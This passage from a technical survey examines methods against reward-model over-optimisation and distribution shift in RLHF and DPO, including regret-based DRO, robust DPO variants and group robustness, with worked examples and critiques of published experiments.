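Suppose two reward functions are plausible, a harsh one under which the best policy earns 2 and a generous one under which the best policy earns 10. Policy P earns 1 under the harsh function and 9 under the generous one, while policy Q earns 2 under both. Q has the better worst-case value, but it earns 8 less than the best policy if the generous function is correct, whereas P earns 1 less than the best policy under either function. Worst-case value favours Q because it compares the two policies only under the harsh function, where no policy can earn more than 2.

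A policy's regret is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy for the same reward function. Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over s in U of [max over π′ of J(π′, s) − J(π, s)]

Wang and colleagues define U as a set of distributions over reward functions, because users differ. A policy's average reward is linear in the rewards, so only the mean reward of each response matters. For each prompt, the set then consists of every list of rewards s with Σ |s(y) − r(y)| ≤ δ, where δ is the total error an adversary may spread over the responses. If the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, the problem splits into one problem per prompt. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so for it the split is only approximate.

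### The adversary and the allocation rule

Under worst-case value, or standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the adversary uses the whole budget to lower the reward of the policy's most likely response. The objective is therefore Σ π(y)r(y) − δ max π(y). The penalty depends only on that response's probability, not on where the proxy ranks it.

Under regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of a response that the policy neglects. Adding δ to the reward of response y makes y worth r(y) + δ but raises the policy's average by only δπ(y). Choosing the most damaging y gives:

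worst-case regret = δ + max over y of [r(y) − δπ(y)] − Σ π(y)r(y)

Splitting the budget across responses can't do more damage than putting it all on y. Adding a unit to y widens the gap between y and the policy's average by 1 − π(y), while taking a unit from another response widens it by that response's probability, which is at most 1 − π(y).

To find the best policy, suppose the maximum in this formula is to be no higher than some threshold t. Each response then needs a probability of at least (r(y) − t)/δ, and any probability left over should go to the response with the highest proxy reward. So every other response gets:

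π(y) = max(r(y) − t, 0)/δ

Lowering t reduces the maximum but moves probability away from the top response. It is worth doing as long as the gaps between the top score and each score above t add up to no more than δ, and the required probabilities add up to no more than one. Wang and colleagues compare this to filling a container with water.

With a small budget, the policy always gives the top-scoring response. With a large one, it becomes:

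π(y) = 1/n + (r(y) − average r)/δ

Here n is the number of possible responses, so the policy approaches the uniform distribution as δ grows. Wang and colleagues give a slightly too weak condition for this formula, which in the running example holds from δ = 5, not from δ = 4. The uniform limit is a doubtful goal for a language model, because almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish, though Wang and colleagues regard it as what a designer would want. A very strong KL penalty at least returns the reference policy.

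### Regret in the running example

C's proxy reward is too high by 4 and the other two are correct, so a budget of 4 is just large enough to include the true reward. At t = 1, C needs a probability of 0.75 and B needs 0.25, which sum to 1, so the regret policy is (0, 0.25, 0.75). The worst-case value is the same for an even split of B and C (3 − 2 = 1) and for the uniform policy (2.33 − 1.33 = 1).

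| Budget δ | Regret policy (A, B, C) | True value | Value if C were worth 4 | Worst-case-value policy (A, B, C) | True value | Value if C were worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.50 | even split or uniform | 1.00 | 3.00 or 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.80 | uniform | 1.00 | 2.33 |

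The regret policy stays closer to the proxy's ranking, which helps if C is the best response but hurts if C is padding. This is why its true value at δ = 4 is half that of the alternative. No policy in the table reaches the reference policy's true value of 1.36.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks the responses exactly as the proxy does, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as that of the worst-case-value policy with the same budget. But when the ranking is correct, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, and neither form of caution is needed. So the theorem shows that the regret policy loses less true value when the proxy can be trusted, and it doesn't cover cases such as C, where the ranking is wrong.

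The shape of the set can matter more than the choice between value and regret. For part of their theory, Wang and colleagues weight each response's error by how well the reward model's training data cover it. If the weights are the reference probabilities, the error on C counts as only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, because C is rare. With a budget of 0.08 and no limit on the policy, maximising worst-case value gives B 95% of the time and C 5%, for a true value of 1.90. Minimising worst-case regret still gives C 75% of the time. A weighted set lets the adversary lower the rewards of rare responses using little of the budget, which is the right pessimism for this example. The regret adversary can also raise those rewards using little of the budget, so a policy that neglects C risks high regret.

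### The bonus added to GRPO

No one can list every response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a change to the reward. Differentiating the formula shows that the response with the largest r(y) − δπ(y) should receive a bonus of δ, while the other rewards stay the same.

In the running example with δ = 4, this quantity is −1.4 for A, 0.48 for B and 3.92 for C at the reference policy. C therefore gets the bonus, and its reward rises from 4 to 8. The bonus moves to B only when C's probability exceeds B's by more than 0.5. This correction therefore first speeds up the move towards C and counteracts it only later, whereas pessimistic methods lower the rewards of doubtful responses.

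A sampled group may not contain the response with the largest value, so the practical version shares the bonus across the group. Each response gets δ multiplied by a weight proportional to exp((r(y) − δπ(y))/τ). A low temperature τ follows the exact formula more closely but makes the estimate noisier. Complete responses have tiny probabilities, so the code divides each probability by the group's total and rescales the budget to match. GRPO then computes advantages from the adjusted rewards, with almost no extra computation. This is possible because measuring error by the sum of absolute differences makes the bonus depend only on the response's own probability. Limiting the largest single error gives the same correction with the budget doubled, but the norms between these two would require the probabilities of unsampled responses.

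### Results for regret

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 updates on prompts from a public dialogue dataset, with 16 responses per prompt. The proxy was a reward model of about 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs labelled by a larger gold model. It agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of test pairs. No method used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest gold reward, measured as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five seeds.

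| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Worst-case value (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

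The best regret method clearly beat DRO, but the two runs differed in budget as well as objective. DRO's budget was fixed, while the regret method's grew during training. The simpler regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one response, did worse than plain GRPO. The advantage over GRPO therefore depends on sharing the bonus among responses and growing the budget, each of which helped in an ablation.

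Every other defence also did worse than GRPO, which conflicts with the results their developers reported. Some of the implementations were weak. The ensemble consisted of five small models of other types, and InfoRM only added a penalty to the ordinary proxy's score, whereas Miao and colleagues trained the policy on InfoRM's own reward. Peak reward also doesn't measure whether a method prevents a later decline.

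Proxy quality affected the results too. With an untuned proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, over-optimisation was worse and the methods differed more. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed similarly.

### Setting the strength without the true reward

Knowing how large a proxy's errors can be isn't enough to choose how strongly to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same five outputs, each with a largest error of 0.9. The first overrates rare, poor outputs, and as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second has its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start, so it is best not to train on that proxy at all.

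One common rule adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues introduced it in 2019. After each batch, the code computes the relative error e = (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + ηe, where η is a small constant. The rule doesn't need the true reward, but the developer still has to choose the target. In the running example, a target of 0.07 gives a better policy than the reference, while a target of 0.39 gives a worse one.

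Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set targets for the rewards themselves. Their "proxy point" is the value of a reward beyond which increasing it further lowers true quality. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while each reward i hits its target θᵢ:

minimise over π: KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every i

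Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training raises while the reward is below its target and lowers while it is above. The weight can become negative, so training can push a reward back down. With a single reward, the solution is one of the ordinary KL-penalised policies, so no target can beat the best β. In the running example, a proxy target of 1.68 gives the β = 2 policy. The method is more useful with several rewards, because it also finds their weights.

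Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. As a proxy for true quality, they used an average of six other text measures, chosen because over-optimisation would lower it. The method beat PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Results were worse when the targets were 10% too high or too low. They were also worse when the targets were found for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated.

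To find the targets, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies without constraints and measured their true quality. Another version used less computation by searching for targets during a single, longer run, but it still needed those measurements. They acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. The same is true of later work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which introduced BSPO, used a learned reward model for its version of the constrained method and found the target by plotting scores against the gold model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that only the average of the policies is sure to converge, but it still takes its thresholds as given.

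Wang and colleagues' growing budget uses the policy's distance from the reference as a sign of likely error:

δ = δ₀ + α KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The inequality behind the KL penalty's guarantee supports this rule. With λ in place of 1/β, it limits the proxy's average absolute error under the policy to (KL + log E_ref[exp(λ|error|)])/λ. The second term is unknown, but it stays the same when the policy changes. In the running example with λ = 1, this limit rises from 0.79 for the β = 2 policy to 3.00 for the β = 0.5 policy, while the actual average error rises from 0.27 to 2.81. The rule therefore determines when to become more cautious, but α and δ₀ still have to be chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest setting δ₀ by comparing proxy and gold scores on a small set of prompts.

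A warning sign from inside the reward model would remove the need for a gold model. *InfoRM* (2024) proposes one, called CSI, computed from the reward model's compressed representation of responses. A developer could stop training or strengthen a penalty when CSI rises, but would still have to decide how large a rise is too much. Developers face the same difficulty with the correlation r that Liu and colleagues assume.

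### A narrower adversary for DPO

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to let the adversary change less. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that earlier robust versions of DPO also guard against unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows the adversary to change only the preference labels. If q is the estimated probability that raters prefer the first response, the adversary can move it as far as:

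q ± √(ρq(1 − q)), within the range from 0 to 1

The parameter ρ sets the strength. The resulting loss is the DPO loss plus a penalty equal to the size of the adversary's change multiplied by the reward gap the policy implies between the two responses. The penalty discourages strong preferences where raters are divided.

If training could fit every pair separately, then for q above one half the policy would learn a preference probability of q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or no preference if that value is below one half. At ρ = 0.1, it would learn no preference from pairs with q between 0.35 and 0.65.

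In the running example, the gap of 1 between B and A shrinks to 0.37, while the mistaken gap of 2 between C and B shrinks only to 1.26. So the method weakens a correct but modest preference proportionally more than a confident error. It also needs graded preferences, from several raters or a judge's probabilities, because with a single yes-or-no label q is 0 or 1 and the penalty disappears.

Kim and colleagues trained a Phi-3-mini model on about 60,000 preference pairs, mixing the true preference probabilities with reversed ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained policy's response above the dataset's preferred response. DrDPO is an earlier robust version of DPO.

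| Method | No reversal | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The paper's text describes DPO-PRO as better at every noise level on this measure, but both older methods did better at 30%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they also did better without noise. The gain at 60% is hardly a sign that DPO-PRO learns well from noisy labels. At that level most of the preference is reversed, so the labels favour the wrong response on average, and every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At ρ = 0.1, the method should therefore learn nothing from any pair, which is the best response to reversed labels.

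The smallest ρ worked best without noise and the largest worked best at 60% noise, but a developer wouldn't know the noise level. In a second task, a Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers. At ρ = 0.1 and without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons, against 55.0% for DPO. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO-PRO won 63.9%, against 45.0% for DPO. These figures are probably unreliable, because robustness can't explain why DPO-PRO's win rate rose by 29 points when the labels got worse.

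### Tuning on the gold reward

Many experiments use the gold model both to choose a method's settings and to report its performance, which biases the results in two ways. One, already seen in the results for ORPO and SignCert-PO, is that the reported performance reflects ideal tuning, which a developer without a gold model can't count on. In the running example, choosing among the four penalty strengths by true value gives β = 2 and a true value of 1.41, while choosing by proxy value gives no penalty and a true value of 0.

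The other bias comes from chance. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of s, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9s too high. A method with only one setting gets no such advantage.

Both problems affect the comparison by Wang and colleagues. They tried five values of α and four of τ, but only for the winning version, and they report no similar search for DRO or the other baselines. The α they chose, 10, was the largest they tried. They describe only one held-out set, of 512 prompts, so they seem to have used the same prompts for tuning and for the final results. The lead of 0.16 over GRPO is therefore less certain than the five seeds suggest.

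Researchers can reduce the bias by giving every method the same number of trials, choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another, and showing performance across a range of strengths. Moskovitz and colleagues matched the number of trials, using ten runs to choose PPO's weights and ten to find the targets for their own method.

Developers can also buy some true labels, but detecting a small difference between policies takes many more labels than detecting a large one. In the running example, with noise-free labels, about six from each policy are enough to separate β = 2 from β = 0.5 by two standard errors. Separating β = 2 from β = 1 takes about 400 from each, even though only the β = 2 policy is better than the reference.

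## Training for the worst mix of prompts and raters

A preference dataset records one mix of prompts and raters, and a deployed model meets another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons for the difference: raters disagree with one another, the sample may be unrepresentative, and preferences change over time. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over the training data prepares for this by minimising the loss on the worst mix within some distance of the observed one:

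minimise over θ: max over P in U of E_P[loss(z; θ)]

θ stands for the model's weights, and z is a training example, usually a prompt with two responses and a label. The adversary in this section changes how much each example counts, whereas those in earlier sections mostly changed the rewards.

### How each uncertainty set changes the data

Suppose the training data fall into four equal groups, and the model's losses on them are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. Ordinary training gives each group a weight of 0.25, so the average loss is 0.60.

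If U contains every mix within a certain KL divergence of the data, the worst mix weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ). A smaller temperature τ corresponds to a larger U. At τ = 0.5, the weights are about 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.61, and the training loss rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

A chi-squared set gives weights proportional to max(loss − η, 0), which grow linearly with the loss. Finding the cut-off η takes a one-dimensional search:

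worst loss = min over η of {η + √((1 + ε) × mean of max(loss − η, 0)²)}

The radius ε is the largest chi-squared divergence allowed. If no weight reaches zero, the worst-case expected loss is the mean loss plus √ε standard deviations.

With a total variation set of radius ρ, the adversary moves a share ρ of the total weight from the lowest-loss examples to the highest-loss example. The table uses three radii, each chosen to give a worst-case loss of 0.91.

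| Uncertainty set | Radius | Weight on loss 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Chi-squared | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Total variation | 0.32 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The weights are similar here because there are only four losses. In a large dataset with one extreme outlier, total variation would give the outlier a third of the weight.

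A Wasserstein set works differently, because its adversary can alter the examples themselves, up to an average distance ρ. For small ρ, the worst loss is approximately:

mean loss + ρ √(mean of ‖∇_z loss‖²)

The added term penalises a policy whose loss changes quickly when its input changes slightly. Text is discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it, and an implementation has to use a continuous version of the input, such as the embeddings that the network computes from the words.

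### Robust versions of RLHF and DPO

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply total variation distance to reward modelling, PPO and DPO. For each batch, a solver finds the worst weights within distance ρ of equal weights, and the update uses the weighted gradient. Weight shifts to the pairs with the highest preference loss in reward modelling and DPO, and to the prompts where the policy's reward, less the KL penalty, is lowest in PPO.

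The PPO version can misjudge which prompts are worst, a problem the other two avoid. Preference data fix only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to the reward for every response to one prompt and fit the data equally well. That prompt would then no longer count towards the worst case, even though the policy's answers to it were no better. Worst-case regret, which Wang and colleagues use for uncertain rewards, would cancel the constant because it subtracts the policy's reward from the best policy's reward on the same prompt.

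*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions of DPO. WDPO adds the Wasserstein gradient penalty to the DPO loss. KLDPO weights each pair's DPO loss by exp(loss/τ) and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum.

In an idealised case, KLDPO is just DPO with a stronger KL penalty. Suppose raters prefer one response to another with probability p, and training can fit every pair of responses separately. Setting the derivative of the KLDPO objective to zero gives a reward gap of:

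log(p/(1 − p)) / (1 + 1/τ)

DPO learns the same gap without the division. Dividing every gap by 1 + 1/τ has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by that factor. In the running example, if raters' choices follow the proxy rewards, KLDPO with β = 1 and τ = 1 produces the β = 2 policy, and the true value rises from 1.31 to 1.41. The two methods can differ on real data, where most pairs have one label and a network can't fit each pair separately. But a fair test of KLDPO should still compare it with DPO at several values of β.

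Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start from REBEL, an algorithm that replaces policy gradients with regression. REBEL samples two responses to a prompt and fits the change in their log probabilities to the difference in their rewards:

loss = ((1/η)[log(π(y₁)/π_old(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_old(y₂))] − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])²

Here η is a step size, and π_old is the policy before the update. Sahu and Wells's DRO-REBEL family of methods minimises the worst-case average of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set. Because the loss uses reward differences, adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect. However, the adversary gives more weight to pairs that the regression fits badly, even if the policy answers those prompts well.

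Their printed chi-squared formula and their algorithm both have 2ε where the correct formula has 1 + ε. For any ε below one half, the printed expression has no minimum, since lowering η always lowers it. It is therefore unclear which radius their chi-squared experiments used.

Robustness may also require more data. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simple class of policies, that the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells point out that this proof has a gap because it applies a bound for a fixed policy to a policy chosen using the data. They prove the faster, square-root rate for DRO-REBEL with KL and Wasserstein sets, so robustness doesn't slow the rate for that method. They conjecture that a similar analysis would work for DPO-based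 methods such as WDPO and KLDPO, but someone would first have to show that the DPO loss meets the necessary conditions. Both proofs assume that the data stay informative about every parameter under every mix in the uncertainty set.

### Reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets the adversary reweight passages within responses. Its method, DRTO, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that also rewards individual tokens. A token's reward depends on how much more probable the token is under a DPO-trained model than under the reference policy.

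DRTO splits each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens that had a probability below 5%. It averages the PPO loss within each span and then takes the worst case over spans in the batch. The KL version uses exponential weights, with the temperature set by a one-dimensional search. The chi-squared version minimises the mean span loss plus √ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the radius. The experiments used radii of 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared, so the worst-case loss can exceed the mean by only about 0.14 standard deviations for KL and 0.32 for chi-squared.

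On freshly sampled responses, PPO's loss for a token is its advantage with the sign reversed, so the high-loss spans that Jin and colleagues call difficult are the ones that did worse than expected. DRTO therefore puts more weight on suppressing bad passages than on encouraging good ones. This could make reasoning more reliable, but it is not directly connected to a change in the prompts.

### Results on real shifts

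The next table compares each robust method with its ordinary version, in percentage points. Except for the Spanish test, which is a translation of GSM8K, the training and test data come from different existing datasets, so the shifts are real. The last column gives the change on data like the training data, if the researchers measured it. For methods with several settings, the table shows one of the better ones.

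| Method | Model | Training data | Shifted test | Change under shift | Change without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation reward model, ρ = 0.2 | Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | +0.6 | – |
| Total variation PPO, ρ = 0.1 | Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench | +1.2, +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Total variation DPO, ρ = 0.8 | Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench | +1.4, +2.4 | +3.5 |
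| KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 | Six tests of general ability | −8 to +19 | – |
| Chi-squared REBEL | Llama 3.2 1B | HelpSteer2 | HH-RLHF | +3.5 | – |
| Chi-squared REBEL | Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | HH-RLHF | +3.0 | – |
| Chi-squared DRTO | Llama 3 8B | OpenMathInstruct | Spanish GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA | +0.8, +4.4, +1.0 | +5.5 |
| KL DRTO | Llama 3 8B | OpenMathInstruct | Spanish GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA | +1.6, +0.8, 0.0 | +4.1 |

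Robust DPO improved more on Unified-Feedback itself than on either unfamiliar dataset, and DRTO gained most on GSM8K, the test closest to its training data. A method that protects against shift should show the opposite pattern, helping most when the data change and perhaps slightly reducing performance when they don't. These methods may have improved training in general, but the results are weak evidence of robustness to shift.

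The reward model experiment also shows that a large uncertainty set can reduce accuracy. Mandal and colleagues trained a reward model on 400,000 pairs and measured how often it scored the better response higher. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, which is worse than guessing. At ρ = 1, the model trains only on the worst pair in each batch.

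Even the small gain at ρ = 0.2 was uneven. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. In a single run broken down by type of reasoning question, accuracy rose by 14 points on one of the seven types and by no more than 5 on any of the others. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why DRO should help with reasoning in particular.

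Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts, with preferences from the reward model ArmoRM, then ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. On the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on instruction following (75% vs 62%) and mathematics (22% vs 3%), but lower on multi-step reasoning over stories (36% vs 44%).

These tests measure whether a model has kept its abilities, not whether it suits people with other preferences. A score of 3% suggests that DPO had badly damaged the model's mathematical ability. A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented this, but the main comparison includes neither the starting model nor DPO at other penalty strengths. The temperature, τ = 0.01, was also extreme. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 between two pairs' losses changes their relative weight by a factor of 22,000, so a few pairs may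 have dominated each batch.

HH-RLHF is a cleaner test of distribution shift because Sahu and Wells kept it out of training. They trained on HelpSteer2 prompts, then checked whether the policy had widened the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected responses in each HH-RLHF pair. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this happened in 73.8% of pairs with REBEL and 77.3% with its chi-squared version, compared with 72.1% for DPO and 74.1% for KLDPO. This measures how a policy ranks existing responses, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the responses it writes.

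Jin and colleagues trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and report a single run of each method. On MATH-500, chi-squared DRTO scored 22.4% and RTO 18.0%. With 500 questions, the sampling error of that difference is about 2.5 points. DRTO also used half RTO's KL coefficient (0.005 instead of 0.01) and twice as many responses per round. The smaller coefficient could explain some of the gain, since Shah and colleagues found that a weaker penalty raised accuracy on mathematics.

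An ablation gives another reason for doubt. Adding the chi-squared term to ordinary PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.2% to 77.4% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 17.0% to 14.2%. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, neither version of DRTO improved on RTO's 80.2%, scoring 79.8% and 80.1%.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, which contains competition problems unlike the training data, KL DRTO scored 40.5%, which plain supervised fine-tuning matched, and RTO scored 37.8%. On HumanEval, a set of short functions, KL DRTO scored 2.4 points lower than RTO. Both versions of DRTO increased training time in mathematics by about a sixth.

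### Results on simulated shifts

Robust training has succeeded most clearly in tests where researchers changed the mix of known rewards between training and testing. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preference labels from a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear, as scored by an emotion classifier, then raised the share of anger at test time. DPO did best near the training mix and got steadily worse as the mix changed, while the robust variants WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level. Sahu and Wells repeated the test and found that chi-squared REBEL had the most stable reward.

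This test introduces no new prompts or raters. A policy optimised less strongly for fear will also lose less when the goal changes to anger, so a larger β might flatten DPO's curve in the same way.

Another test used ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 qualities. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on labels that weighted two of these qualities equally, then tested it on five scores, at least some of which were not used in training. The shift is only partial, because the same reward model computes the new scores. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores, and in one setting the five included both training goals. The advantage therefore also appeared without a shift, which makes it hard to attribute to robustness, as with DRTO.

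### Known groups of raters

When developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can define the worst case over groups instead of single examples. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) computes a DPO loss for each group and minimises the largest. To limit the cost to everyone else, it also offers a compromise:

(1 − χ) × weighted average of the group losses + χ × largest group loss

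With the four losses from the start of the section, equal group weights and χ = 0.5, the objective is 0.90 and the worst group has 62.5% of the influence. Unlike a KL set, this rule gives extra weight to only one group at a time.

A group can have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, even when the model fits their answers as well as possible. If they are evenly divided on every question, the lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.37 for a group that agrees 88% of the time. Training for the worst group would therefore keep emphasising the divided group even after the policy had learned all it could from that group's answers. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix this, but developers would have to estimate it.

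Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proposed MaxMin-RLHF for cases where developers don't know the groups. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the preferences into subpopulations, learns a reward function for each, and then trains a policy for the worst-off:

maximise over π: min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)]

Suppose 90% of users give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 2, while the other 10% give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. A policy that maximises the average reward always chooses B, for an average of 1.8, but the minority gets 0. The max-min policy always chooses A, so both groups get 1. A compromise of the kind above, applied to rewards and with groups weighted by size, switches from B to A when χ passes 0.44. Choosing χ therefore means deciding how much the majority should give up, which preference data can't determine. Comparing the groups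 also requires knowing where each group's reward scale starts, which can't be inferred from pairwise choices.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three adversaries, each with its own radius. One changes the proportions of the groups, another perturbs the embeddings of the prompts, and the third reverses some of the preference labels. If the label adversary can reverse a share ρ of the labels, the DPO loss for a pair with reward gap m becomes:

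−log σ(m) + ρ max(m, 0)

The added term stops the policy from becoming too confident. At ρ = 0.1, it limits the learned gap for a pair with one label to 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% preference. In the paper's theory, the size of the smallest group determines how quickly the error shrinks, so a large dataset doesn't help much if one group is tiny.

Groups can also consist of prompts. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and regroup them as the model improves. An adversary then gives more weight to groups with high average loss. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 problems. The share of test problems solved within eight attempts was 9.0–13.1% higher, in relative terms, than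 with GRPO.

A separate version kept the weights unchanged and sampled more responses for some groups, with the same total. It gained almost as much, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing effort to where the model can still learn. Reweighting helps little on the hardest problems, because when all of a problem's responses are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so they provide no useful reward signal at any weight.

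### Mislabelled preferences

Robustness to shift and robustness to wrong labels can require treating the same example in opposite ways. Suppose a policy's reward gap is 2 in favour of the better response in every pair, and 10% of the labels are reversed. The DPO loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a reversed one. At τ = 1, KLDPO gives the reversed labels 45% of the weight.

DrDPO, by Junkang Wu and colleagues, also belongs to the DRO family but reverses the sign, weighting each pair by exp(−loss/τ). In the same example, the wrong labels' share falls from 10% to 1.5%. DrDPO therefore discounts the surprising examples that the previous method emphasises.

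If developers know the error rate, they can correct for it directly. The rDPO method of Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assumes that each label is reversed with probability ε and uses this loss:

[(1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, so that raters choose the better one 88% of the time. If 10% of labels are reversed, the data show the better one chosen only 80% of the time, and DPO learns a gap of 1.42. The corrected loss recovers the gap of 2, while KLDPO at τ = 1 would shrink the gap from 1.42 to 0.71. But the correction needs the right ε, and it assumes that errors are random, so it can't remove a bias that raters share.

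Another method, R3M, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Sahu and Wells write that it fits the reward model and the outliers together, with a penalty that favours few outliers.

None of these methods can distinguish a mistaken label from a minority view using the loss alone. Giving surprising labels less weight reduces the effect of mistakes but can also discount a small group's views, while giving them more weight preserves those views but can amplify mistakes. Developers need other information to decide which to do, such as repeated labels from the same person or a record of who the raters are.

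Sparse data are a separate problem, because a response with few comparisons has an uncertain reward even if every label is right. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network, linked by comparisons. Poorly connected responses get a larger deduction κ. The method multiplies each response's probability under the DPO policy by exp(−κ/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the running example, C appears in few comparisons, but the paper's formula makes its deduction less than twice that of A or B.

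In a grid world with twice the randomness at test time, the method scored 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke 73% fewer constraints. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy stayed at 58%. The Qwen test used one ambiguity score for the whole prompt, and when every response to a prompt gets the same deduction, rescaling cancels it and the policy doesn't change.

### When the preference model is wrong

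The Bradley-Terry model can fail even with correct labels and an unchanged population. It can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, train a second, more flexible preference model and use it to steady the first. Their loss has three parts:

loss on the real labels − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs from π_ref

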